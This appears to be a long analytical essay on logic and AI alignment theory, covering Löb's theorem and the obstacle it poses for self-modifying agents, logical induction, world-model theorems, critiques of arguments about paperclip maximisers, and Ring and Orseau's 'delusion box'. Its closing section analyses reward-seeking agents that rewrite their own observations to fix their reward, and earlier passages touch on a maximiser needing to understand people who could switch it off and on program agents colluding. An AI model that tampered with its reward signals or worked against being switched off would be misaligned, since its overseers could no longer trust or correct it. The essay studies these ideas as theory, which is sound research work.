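Both theorems are about formal theories. A formal theory, T, consists of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them, and some computer program must be able to list the axioms. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is an example. Since sentences and proofs can be given code numbers, a theory that can express enough arithmetic can also express facts about its own proofs. The theorems use these symbols:

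- φ (phi) stands for any sentence in T's language.
- T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ.
- □φ is itself a sentence in T's language, and means that T has a proof of φ.
- ⊥ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.
- ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser later gave it, is that every consistent theory of this kind leaves some sentences neither proved nor disproved. Gödel's second theorem concerns one sentence in particular, the theory's own consistency:

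if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. This is surprising, because one might expect a good theory to prove that principle for every sentence.

The proof uses a sentence ψ (psi) that is equivalent in T to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T can reason as follows:

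1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ.
2. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because the two are equivalent. Together with step 1, this means that T proves φ.
3. If T proves φ, then φ is true, by the assumption. So if T proves ψ, then φ.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
5. Since T has proved ψ, φ follows from step 3.

Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥ means the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so a theory that proved it would also prove ⊥.

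### Whether a fixed goal is a formal system

Claude argues that any goal "complex enough to be interesting" is a formal system, because it has success criteria and rules for what serves it. The goal would then be either inconsistent or incomplete, by Gödel's theorem. An inconsistent goal fails because it contains contradictory directives, so pursuing it in one place undermines it in another. Claude expects this of the paperclip maximiser. An incomplete goal leaves some cases open, and the agent can settle them only by extending the goal, which is then no longer fixed.

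But Gödel's theorem applies to theories, and a utility function is not a theory. It has no axioms and proves nothing.

| | Formal theory | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | Sentences and rules of inference | A rule that gives outcomes numbers |
| When it is inconsistent | It proves a sentence and its negation | It gives one outcome two different numbers |
| When it is incomplete | It neither proves nor disproves some sentence | It gives some outcome no number |

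A rule that counts paperclips need not have either fault. The conflict that Claude describes, between success in one place and failure in another, is an ordinary trade-off. If a new factory would make 900 paperclips but use steel that an old factory would have turned into 300, the maximiser gains 600 and builds it. Goals can have gaps, as when nobody has settled how small a paperclip may be, but these come from vague terms and are unrelated to Gödel's theorem. Complexity isn't enough to make the theorem apply either. For example, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is both consistent and complete.

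A defender could reply that one can write the goal as a theory by adding "the right action is the one that leads to the most paperclips" to the axioms of physics and arithmetic. That theory would be incomplete, so it might not settle which action is right in every case, but the gap would be in the agent's knowledge of how to get paperclips. An agent with the open-ended compassion that Claude recommends would have the same gap, because it also must work out what its actions will do.

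Claude also argues that a goal fixed in advance would have to contain the answer to every future case, including cases that depend on the agent's own later choices. This is a good objection to listing the right action for every situation, but it doesn't apply to a rule. The rules of multiplication don't contain the product of every pair of numbers, and working out a new product doesn't change them.

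### A goal that depends on an undecidable question

Some goals depend on questions that an agent may never settle. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. For any sound theory of the kind Gödel studied, some programs run forever although the theory can't prove that they do.

Suppose an agent wants paperclips if one such program runs forever, and staples if it halts. The agent has enough steel for 1,000 of either and thinks the program is 90% likely to run forever. Making paperclips has an expected value of 900, and making staples 100, so the agent makes paperclips. It may always be uncertain whether the program halts, but it doesn't contradict itself or need a new goal.

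Logical induction, the market-like method of assigning probabilities that Taylor relies on, gives this kind of answer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a program runs forever but the theory can't prove it, the probability of its halting never falls to zero. The reasoner still learns not to expect the program to halt within any time limit a computer could calculate.

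### The Löbian obstacle

Gödel's and Löb's theorems cause difficulty for an agent that acts only on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models self-improvement with "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

In a simple version, G is the sentence "the warehouse will hold at least 1,000 paperclips", and *b* → G means that if an agent performs action *b*, then G is true. The agent reasons in the theory T and performs an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule.

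1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will perform *b* only if T proves *b* → G.
2. It can't list the successor's actions in advance. If it could work them all out, it would have little need for a more capable successor. So it needs an argument that covers any action the successor might choose.
3. That argument has to get from "T proves that *b* leads to G" to "*b* leads to G". The agent therefore needs T to prove □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) for every action *b*.
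4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves *b* → G for every action *b*, including melting down the warehouse.

If the agent adopts the general principle that whatever T proves is true, the principle also covers ⊥, so T proves a contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can approve anything, including its successor. A consistent agent therefore can't approve its successor by this route, even though the successor would reason exactly as it does.

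So an agent that reasons in a single theory makes a mistake if it adopts complete trust in that theory as one of its axioms. Loosemore was right that a machine should not treat its own reasoning as infallible, and this is a stronger reason than the ones he gave. But the mistake does not depend on the machine's goal. A machine designed to cure malaria would also make it by adopting that axiom, and a paperclip maximiser does not need the axiom.

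Löb's theorem can also help two agents rely on each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses DupocBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents whose code it can read. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would make them cooperate, so this particular statement is true if it has a proof. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, a proof exists once the limit is high enough, so both copies find it and cooperate. Neither has to assume that everything the theory proves is true.

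### Weaker theories and restricted successors

One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, because T₁₀ proves that whatever T₉ proves is true, without having to prove the same about itself. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₈, and so on. After ten steps, the latest agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Starting with a higher theory allows more steps, but each agent still has a weaker theory than its maker, which is odd for a process meant to produce improvement.

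Another option is to restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting another agent's judgement about one action from endorsing every judgement it might make. Only the second kind of trust faces the full difficulty. The paper suggests letting the new agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean making some parts of its code off limits. The drawback is that the improved reasoner never gets full control of what it does.

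*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens what agents know about their own beliefs. In its model, anything an agent knows is true and its beliefs never contradict each other, but it doesn't always know whether it knows something. This blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, which requires that an agent with a proof can also prove that it has one. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents modest, because they trust particular beliefs they have proofs for but not their beliefs in general. This is a plausible model of people, but a machine that reasons in Peano arithmetic can't simply drop the required step, because facts about which proofs exist are facts of arithmetic that it can prove.

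### Trust with a margin of error

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the agents in the Löbian obstacle don't maximise utility. They insist on proof, while an ordinary paperclip maximiser compares the average outcomes of its options and will act on an 80% chance. The book adds that a proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that the agent's memory is reliable, so it is no more certain than a statistical calculation. This argument removes the reason for demanding proof, but an agent still has to decide how far to trust its own probabilities.

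Self-reference can also make an agent's probabilities inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "The agent gives L a probability below 50%." Suppose that the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives L less than 50%, it can see that L is true and should be certain of it, which contradicts the probability it gave. If it gives L 50% or more, it can see that L is false and should give it a probability of zero, which is also a contradiction.

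In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an agent can avoid the contradiction if it knows its own probabilities only approximately. Their reflection principle is:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

Here *a* and *b* are any two fractions, and the P inside the brackets is the agent's own description of its probabilities. The agent can be sure that its probability for φ lies between any two fractions on either side of it, however close together they are, but it never learns the exact value. It gives L exactly 50% and can't tell whether that is slightly too low. The approach is also impractical because no computer could feasibly run the system, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust*.

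### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues achieve something similar with a method that a computer can carry out in principle. They treat each sentence as a share worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it isn't. The share's price on day *n*, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for the sentence φ on that day. A theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proved sentences, while computer programs called traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

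This condition has many consequences. Suppose, for example, that a simple program can generate a series of theorems whose proofs take years to find. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 50 cents, a trader could buy every one and collect a dollar each time one was proved. The reasoner must therefore learn the pattern and raise its prices well before the proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

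The reasoner comes to trust its own later opinions in the same way. Roughly, the desired form of trust is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*.

If the reasoner learns that it will later be more than 80% sure of a sentence φ, it should become at least 80% sure of φ now. This rule can't hold exactly for every sentence. Let φ be "my later probability for this sentence will be below 80%." If the reasoner learns that its later probability for φ will be above 80%, it knows that φ is false, so it shouldn't become 80% sure of φ.

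Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version in which the reasoner sees its later probability with limited precision. The answer to "Is it above 80%?" rises gradually from no to yes over a small range. If that range is one percentage point, a later probability of 80.5% counts as half a yes. The theorem then holds approximately, with an error that shrinks to zero over time.

This self-trust is stronger than expecting one's opinion to stay the same on average. A reasoner could be 50% sure of φ today and expect to be 50% sure on average tomorrow, yet suspect that it will misread the evidence and become certain of the wrong answer. The self-trust theorem rules out that suspicion in the long run.

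The fuller account, *Logical Induction* (2016), considers what the reasoner believes about its own axioms. If they are consistent, it becomes nearly certain that they lead to no contradiction in proofs up to a length limit, even if that limit grows from day to day as fast as any computable function. But it never becomes fully certain that no proof of any length contains one. It can learn to trust a stronger theory than its own in the same limited way, and to distrust an inconsistent theory long before anyone could find the contradiction.

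So a reasoner can have a good deal of trust in itself without contradiction. But logical induction's guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. The method also wastes computing power and doesn't choose actions. Demski and colleagues add that its early probabilities can be almost anything. A logical inductor might therefore be badly wrong on any particular day, and no one could tell from the theorem.

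### Newer results on self-modifying agents

Demski and colleagues return to agents that act. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to change that version given the chance, and a design tiles if earlier versions trust later ones. They start from Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

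An agent using UDT 1.1, one version of the theory, chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. Any plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If only behaviour affects the outcome, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. But this agent has already chosen all its future actions, so it never has to trust a decision that it can't foresee.

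UDT 1.0 makes one choice at a time, which is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate its choices. In one example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. It can therefore get $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to modify itself.

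Demski and colleagues assume that such conflicts don't arise and prove that a UDT 1.0 agent then has no reason to modify itself. The agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but doesn't need to know what those choices will be. It can therefore trust choices that it can't list, which the proof-based agent could not do. However, they have to assume that the agent already knows how *good* its later choice will be, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. They also allow each modification to change only one response, and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

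A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about value. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. The paper also shows that an agent that learns from its rewards can shrink this error to zero on average. This result still requires assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, unless the agent accepts a possibly suboptimal policy or must keep exploring.

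A low average error can hide serious mistakes. If the error is 1 on days 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and zero on every other day, the average over the first 1,000 days is only 0.004. But if the error on day 100 leads the agent to damage itself permanently, it may be unable to learn anything afterwards. Demski and colleagues recognise a related limit, which is that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have observed all the consequences.

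### What a proof of soundness would be worth

Current self-improving systems use feedback and experience, rather than proofs, to update a language model or the prompts, memory and tools around it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the Gödel machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Current systems avoid the Löbian obstacle because they don't require such proofs, but the quality of their improvements is limited by the quality of their feedback. EURISKO, a 1980s program that revised its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to remove the bad ones.

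An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory of the kind Gödel studied never proves its own consistency, so if a maximiser found such a proof in its own theory, it should conclude that the theory was inconsistent. A stronger theory can prove a weaker one consistent, as standard set theory does for Peano arithmetic, but the maximiser would then have to trust the stronger theory. Its failure to prove its own consistency is no evidence that it is deluded, because a perfectly sound reasoner would also fail.

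## Whether a narrow goal makes an agent's picture of the world less accurate

An agent can reason consistently and still have a poor picture of the world. Critics of the paperclip maximiser suspect that its goal would leave it with a poor picture, either because an agent that cares about only one thing learns little about anything else, or because it has to avoid looking closely at the goal itself. Others expect agents with better goals to outcompete it. How much an agent has to know depends on what it has to do, and recent theorems make this connection precise.

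### What competence requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to carry out many long tasks must have learned how its environment works. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action has a fixed probability, P, of leading from one state to another. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Someone gives it a goal, which may be to reach a certain state, reach several in order, or complete any one of several such sequences. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

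The agent needn't be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give this agent goals and see how it chooses can then calculate an estimate, P̂, of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a machine turns wire into a good paperclip 80% of the time, and an observer doesn't know this. The observer asks the agent to run the machine 100 times and get either at most *r* good clips or more than *r*. The agent's first move commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent goes for more than 50 if *r* is 50, and for at most 95 if *r* is 95. A perfect agent switches when *r* reaches 80, so by varying *r*, the observer can find the machine's success rate without seeing it run. The agent could switch at the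 right value only if its rule for choosing actions somehow contained that rate.

For a true probability of 80%, the largest possible errors are as follows:

| Depth of the longest goals | Error if δ is 10% | Error if δ is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| 100 | 6 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 2 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

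An agent with a δ of 90% may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but even this agent must have an accurate model if its tasks are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If something happens 0.1% of the time, an agent with a δ of 10% and goals of depth 100 could be wrong about its probability by nearly half a percentage point, almost five times the true figure, and might treat the event as impossible.

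The result doesn't hold for an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. This agent only has to know which of two levers is more likely to drop a paperclip into the tray, not how much more likely, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities, even partly, from such an agent's choices.

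They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee that any of them had an accurate model of the environment. The models extracted from the agents were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided the random choosers have more than half the best possible chance of success. Choosing partly at random therefore doesn't let an agent succeed that often without learning about its environment.

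These theorems limit how deluded a competent agent can be. M'Naghten's rent and invoices were weak evidence of a sound mind, because those tasks didn't depend on what he was deluded about. An agent that did well at every long task in its environment couldn't be badly wrong about anything that commonly happens there, because the error would make it fail some of those tasks.

Some errors could still remain. If the temperature and colour of a heated wire always change together, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other. A belief that paperclips are objectively good could be false without making any of the agent's predictions wrong. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem concerns the information contained in an agent's choices and doesn't establish what the agent knows.

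The theorem is about agents that can achieve many goals, whereas the maximiser has only one final goal. This difference matters less if the maximiser can do other jobs in exchange for paperclips. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who gives people a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip, and says that we would have no special difficulty working out how to make them. In the same way, a customer could pay the maximiser in paperclips to bring about any state they chose. A maximiser that could earn paperclips through a wide range of such jobs would need an accurate model of them all, while one that could only make paperclips might know much less.

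### Right about steel and wrong about music

A world-model may cover different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what helps the agent to predict and decide, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. In the extreme case, a model is accurate only where accuracy affects the reward. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right expected utility for every plan under consideration, whatever else it gets wrong. For single actions, this means that

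Σ P̂(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

for every action *a*. The model's probabilities, P̂, can differ from the true ones as long as the totals agree. Google DeepMind's program MuZero learned chess and Go with a model in this spirit. Its training rewarded it for predicting good moves and the value of positions, and never required it to reconstruct the board.

Suppose a clip-making agent can use soft or hard steel, and a radio in its workshop plays either Bach or Beethoven.

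| | In fact | In the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that soft steel bends without snapping | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that hard steel bends without snapping | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the next piece is by Bach | 30% | 80% |
| Expected clips from 1,000 lengths of soft steel | 900 | 900 |
| Expected clips from 1,000 lengths of hard steel | 600 | 600 |

The model is value-equivalent for the choice between the two kinds of steel. The agent picks soft steel, and correcting its belief about the radio wouldn't help it make more paperclips.

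Whether the agent is deluded about the music depends on its evidence. If its model contained nothing about composers, the agent would be ignorant, and if it had never heard the radio, a mistaken forecast would be an ordinary error. But if it has recorded hundreds of broadcasts and still expects Bach 80% of the time, it meets the definition of delusion. Indifference can cause this as well as stubbornness, because an agent that can do only a limited amount of thinking may never check the recordings. Its goal doesn't depend on the delusion, so the agent would go on making paperclips if someone corrected the error.

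The error starts to lose the agent paperclips as soon as it has another option. Suppose a visitor offers 1,000 lengths of soft steel to anyone who correctly guesses the next composer. The agent guesses Bach and expects 720 paperclips from the bet, which is 80% of 900. The bet is really worth 270, and a guess of Beethoven would have been worth 630. The model is no longer value-equivalent, because it gives the wrong total for one of the plans now available. An agent that can do more therefore has to model more of the world accurately.

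### Whether a goal that needs the whole universe is narrow

The paperclip maximiser wants only paperclips, but almost everything affects how many there will be. *instrumental goals equally tractable*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, breaks its plan into subgoals. To make the most paperclips, the maximiser has to control matter, which requires exploring the universe. For that it needs interstellar probes, and it has to gather the materials for each probe in one place. Subgoals near the bottom of this chain include laying rails for a cart of titanium and pushing a lever upwards. The maximiser must pursue each subgoal without interfering with the ones above it.

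The maximiser therefore needs broad knowledge even though its goal is narrow. A machine built to make exactly 1,000 paperclips and then stop could get by with a rough knowledge of wire. An unlimited maximiser needs to know physics, economics and, as long as people can switch it off, a good deal about people. It may need to learn about music, since music affects how people spend their time and money. Long plans also make rare events matter. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any day happens about once every 2,700 years. A workshop can ignore it, but a project lasting for the life of the universe has to plan for it.

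Narrowing could still harm the maximiser's world-model. It has to use the model it already has to guess which subjects are worth studying. If that model wrongly treats ocean chemistry as irrelevant to steel, the maximiser may never collect the data that would correct it. An agent with some curiosity of its own might find the mistake by accident. But the maximiser can foresee this problem, and setting aside some resources for unplanned research would be a sensible way to get more paperclips. If it sets aside too little, it will remain ignorant of some things, but this isn't delusion, because it isn't ignoring evidence it has.

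### The argument for a protected blind spot

Claude and Hiveism have a different reason to expect a gap in the maximiser's knowledge. They think that the gap would be about the goal itself, and that no amount of research into other subjects would close it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A general intelligence can notice any of its own assumptions and revise it.
2. Its goal is one of these assumptions, and it will see that the goal is arbitrary if it looks.
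3. To keep the goal, it therefore has to stop itself from looking.
4. An agent that can't examine one of its assumptions is no longer fully general, so it has limited its own intelligence.
5. To predict minds that have seen through their own goals, it has to reproduce their insight within itself. It must then suppress that insight, and the cost of doing so grows with its ability.
6. So a highly capable agent can't keep a fixed goal for good.

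Claude supports the opening premise with the example of a bird. Evolution can supply the idea of a nest, but building one in a particular tree raises problems that the inherited idea doesn't cover, and intelligence handles those. This is a reasonable account of intelligence. It implies that a general agent *can* examine its goal, which the maximiser has no reason to dispute.

The first problem is that the goal is not an assumption. If an assumption turns out to be false, an agent that wants accurate beliefs has a reason to drop it. The maximiser can examine its many assumptions *about* its goal, such as where the goal came from and what counts as a paperclip, without giving up its utility function.

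The third premise also conflicts with Claude's concession that understanding doesn't supply motivation. The maximiser needs a blind spot only if examining its goal would weaken its motivation to pursue it, and the essay doesn't explain how it would.

If the maximiser did refuse to look, how much intelligence it lost would depend on what it was protecting. It would lose very little by never asking "What if I wanted staples instead?", since the answer has no bearing on how to smelt iron. Defending a false belief would do more damage, because an agent determined to believe that its 400 staples are paperclips must also explain away how they behave in paper, what its customers complain about and why its stocktakes never agree. Dr Moreau's view that a partial disorder affects the whole mind is plausible for an agent defending a false belief, but not for one that has merely left a question unasked.

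### Whether modelling a view means holding it

Claude thinks the premise about modelling other minds is the strongest part of the argument, and states it as "A faithful model of the recognition is an instance of the recognition." A maximiser will meet people who hold their goals lightly. If it can predict them well only by going through their reasoning, it will keep having the thought it forbids itself.

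But an agent can often predict how someone will act without sharing the view behind the action. A shopkeeper who knows that a monk owns nothing and refuses gifts can predict that he won't take a bribe, without having any insight into the emptiness of possessions. More detailed predictions may require more detailed simulation, up to running a complete copy of the monk's mind, and that copy might well have the insight. The maximiser would still treat the copy as a source of predictions, just as a computer that emulates another machine runs that machine's programs without adopting its settings. Even if the copy convinced the maximiser that all goals are arbitrary, the maximiser could keep pursuing its own.

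The premise would also apply in the other direction. If modelling a mind accurately meant coming to share its outlook, a compassionate mind that modelled a paperclip maximiser would start to want paperclips. It would then have to suppress that desire, which would get harder as its ability grew. Claude doesn't explain why a mind would gain insight by simulating another mind but wouldn't pick up fixed goals in the same way.

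Modelling other people's views could more plausibly change a system's own views if it used the same machinery to predict others and to decide for itself. Human empathy seems to work partly like this, and a trained network might too. A maximiser built this way could drift from its goal after long study of people who didn't share it. That would be a design fault, which the maximiser would have a reason to repair, and other designs needn't have it.

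Claude also expects suppression to use up nearly all of a very capable agent's resources. This doesn't follow from the claim that suppression takes more resources as ability grows. If suppressing the insight adds 5% to the computation each simulation needs, an agent that runs a thousand times as many simulations needs a thousand times as much extra computation, but that is still only 5% more than it would need otherwise.

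As a human example, Claude suggests that psychopaths can't hold two conflicting perspectives in mind at once, but offers no evidence for this. Even if it were true, it would be a fact about how certain human abilities go together. The blind-spot argument works best against agents whose goals rest on a false belief, such as the AI that wants souls to go to heaven. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid recognizing that its belief is false, and modeling better-informed people accurately would keep reminding it.

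### Land's claim that intelligence becomes the goal

Claude also predicts that an agent with a sealed-off goal will lose to rivals that are still growing. The philosopher Nick Land made a similar argument years earlier. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself, to be efficient and to acquire resources, and most writers on AI treat these aims as means to something else. Land thinks they are the only real purposes. According to *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post that quotes him at length, his reason is that every final goal found in nature began as a means and then outgrew its use. Land calls this "hypertrophy of an instrumental value". The post describes this as plausible for human values such as loyalty and altruism, which helped our ancestors pass on their genes and which we now care about for their own sake.

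This history doesn't support Land's conclusion very well. If means regularly turn into ends, an AI that spent its training collecting wire might come to want wire for its own sake. The process favours intelligence over wire only if agents that value intelligence do better afterwards.

In her *book review xenosystems*, Jessica Taylor explains Land's idea of a "will-to-think", a drive to reflect on everything, including one's own values. Land regards refusing to reflect in this way as deliberate stupidity, and thinks agents that refuse would probably lose a conflict with agents that don't. Taylor thinks this argument defeats loose versions of orthogonality, in which intelligence serves the values people already have, because people have to elaborate and change those values through a good deal of thinking before they apply to the real universe. She thinks the argument doesn't defeat the more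 technical versions as easily, and those are mostly about AIs.

Land's best-known example is a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks that refusing the pill puts some value above thought, and that any reasoned defence of this choice already relies on thought. But an agent can reason its way to a decision to think less, as people do when they stop planning a journey in order to catch the train. A paperclip maximiser would estimate the chance that it would still want paperclips after taking the pill, and would take it if it expected to end up with more paperclips as a result. It would decide whether to build a successor in the same way.

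### The running cost of a thin goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates Land's argument in terms of the extra work a maximiser has to do. Besides translating its goal into each new theory, it has to learn enough to beat every competitor, reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue power directly. The essay argues that this extra work is a handicap, and that it decides who wins if the competition lasts long enough.

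Small handicaps add up. If one agent's resources grow by 10% a year and a paperclip maximiser loses a twentieth of that growth to maintaining its goal, the first agent will have ten times the maximiser's resources after about 500 years. If the maximiser loses only a hundredth of the growth, reaching the same lead takes about 2,500 years.

The upkeep might not be a fixed share of growth. A maximiser has to translate its goal only when its picture of the world changes, and one translation can serve every factory it owns, so the upkeep per factory falls as it expands. Until it starts making paperclips, it can behave exactly like its rivals and put everything into research and growth. *instrumental goals equally tractable* adds that any competent agent must already coordinate thousands of small plans, so one more condition above them all should make little difference. An agent that wanted resources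 for their own sake would still have to work out how to build the probes, which takes most of the thinking.

The entry also considers the possibility that looking after a goal really takes 5% more computation. It argues that an agent should accept this, because a more efficient assistant that hoards resources and never gives them back is useless to it. This is a good reason to do the extra computation, but it doesn't help the agent win a close race against rivals that don't have to do it.

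It isn't clear that competition favours intelligence either. One reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed out that ants have been very successful without much intelligence, and that a world where simple programs need very few resources to copy themselves might favour huge numbers of quick, unsophisticated agents. The author replied that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That is true, but it shows only that intelligence can win some contests. Extra thinking still helps an agent compete only if the benefit outweighs the resources it uses.

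A maximiser could also become powerful enough early on to stop any rival from arising, leaving nobody to exploit its handicap. The essay calls this the strongest objection to its argument, and replies that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it had never imagined. These tasks take intelligence, but a maximiser has every reason to be intelligent as a means to its goal. A better reply is that parts of the ruler could still compete, with some gaining computing power at the expense of the rest. Some writers fear this would produce a system that has lost every value except its own expansion. They call such a system Pythia, a name they take from Land, after the oracle at Delphi. A ruler that foresaw this could compare itself with old copies and restore them if it had drifted, but it is unknown whether such checks could work for billions of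 years.

### Losing without being deluded

Even if Land is right about who wins, the losers needn't have been mistaken about anything. Suppose a paperclip maximiser works out that a faster-growing rival will take over its factories in 100 years. It could give up paperclips now and survive as something else, or carry on and make ten million paperclips before the end. If no other option would produce more, it carries on, even though it has correctly predicted its own defeat. It would be deluded if it saw satellite pictures of the rival's factories spreading and still believed it would win, but an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake could make the same mistake.

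*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* comes close to confusing not caring about a fact with not knowing it when it describes a conquering maximiser as too oblivious to notice that its goal is an accident of training. A maximiser could notice this and not care, just as people go on loving their children after learning that evolution gave them that love. Competition also doesn't reliably reward accurate beliefs. An agent that overestimates its own strength may survive because it scares off a rival that would have attacked if the agent had judged itself accurately.

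## Whether an agent can rule out that it is deluded

A paperclip maximiser has good reason to find out whether it is deluded, since false beliefs usually lead it to make fewer paperclips. But it has to investigate with the same senses and reasoning that may be at fault. Its senses may mislead it because something, possibly the agent itself, has tampered with them.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They divide the world outside the agent into an inner environment, where things actually happen, and a "delusion box" that sits between this environment and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts: something to do in the inner environment and a program, *d*, for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives

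*o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ).

The program *d* at first passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program. Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ in what gives them utility and how they weigh the future. Like Hutter's AIXI, all four are ideal reasoners that give some weight to every computable environment.

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
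| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting the next observation | Replaces the world with a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

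Suppose the reward-seeking agent gives probability *p* to the existence of the box and earns an average reward of *r* by honest work. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent assumes it would earn full reward if there were no box. It therefore uses the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is 71% if honest work earns 0.6 and 91% if it earns 0.9. The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower probability, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If real success takes ten steps and fake success takes three, the threshold is 1/128.

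The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that behaves as intended. It learns most from observations it didn't expect, and the output of a program it wrote can't surprise it for long. It can learn more from the inner environment, which is more complex. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows how its environment works, and they expect a learning agent to eventually behave similarly. They present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

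*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) explains that this agent seeks observations it considers improbable, which amounts to seeking knowledge only if nothing in the environment is random. It would watch tosses of a fair coin forever, because each toss makes its history less probable, even though it learns nothing from them. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also describes the agent as distracted by noise. A revised design gets utility only when it becomes less uncertain about which environment it is in, so it would lose interest in the coin.

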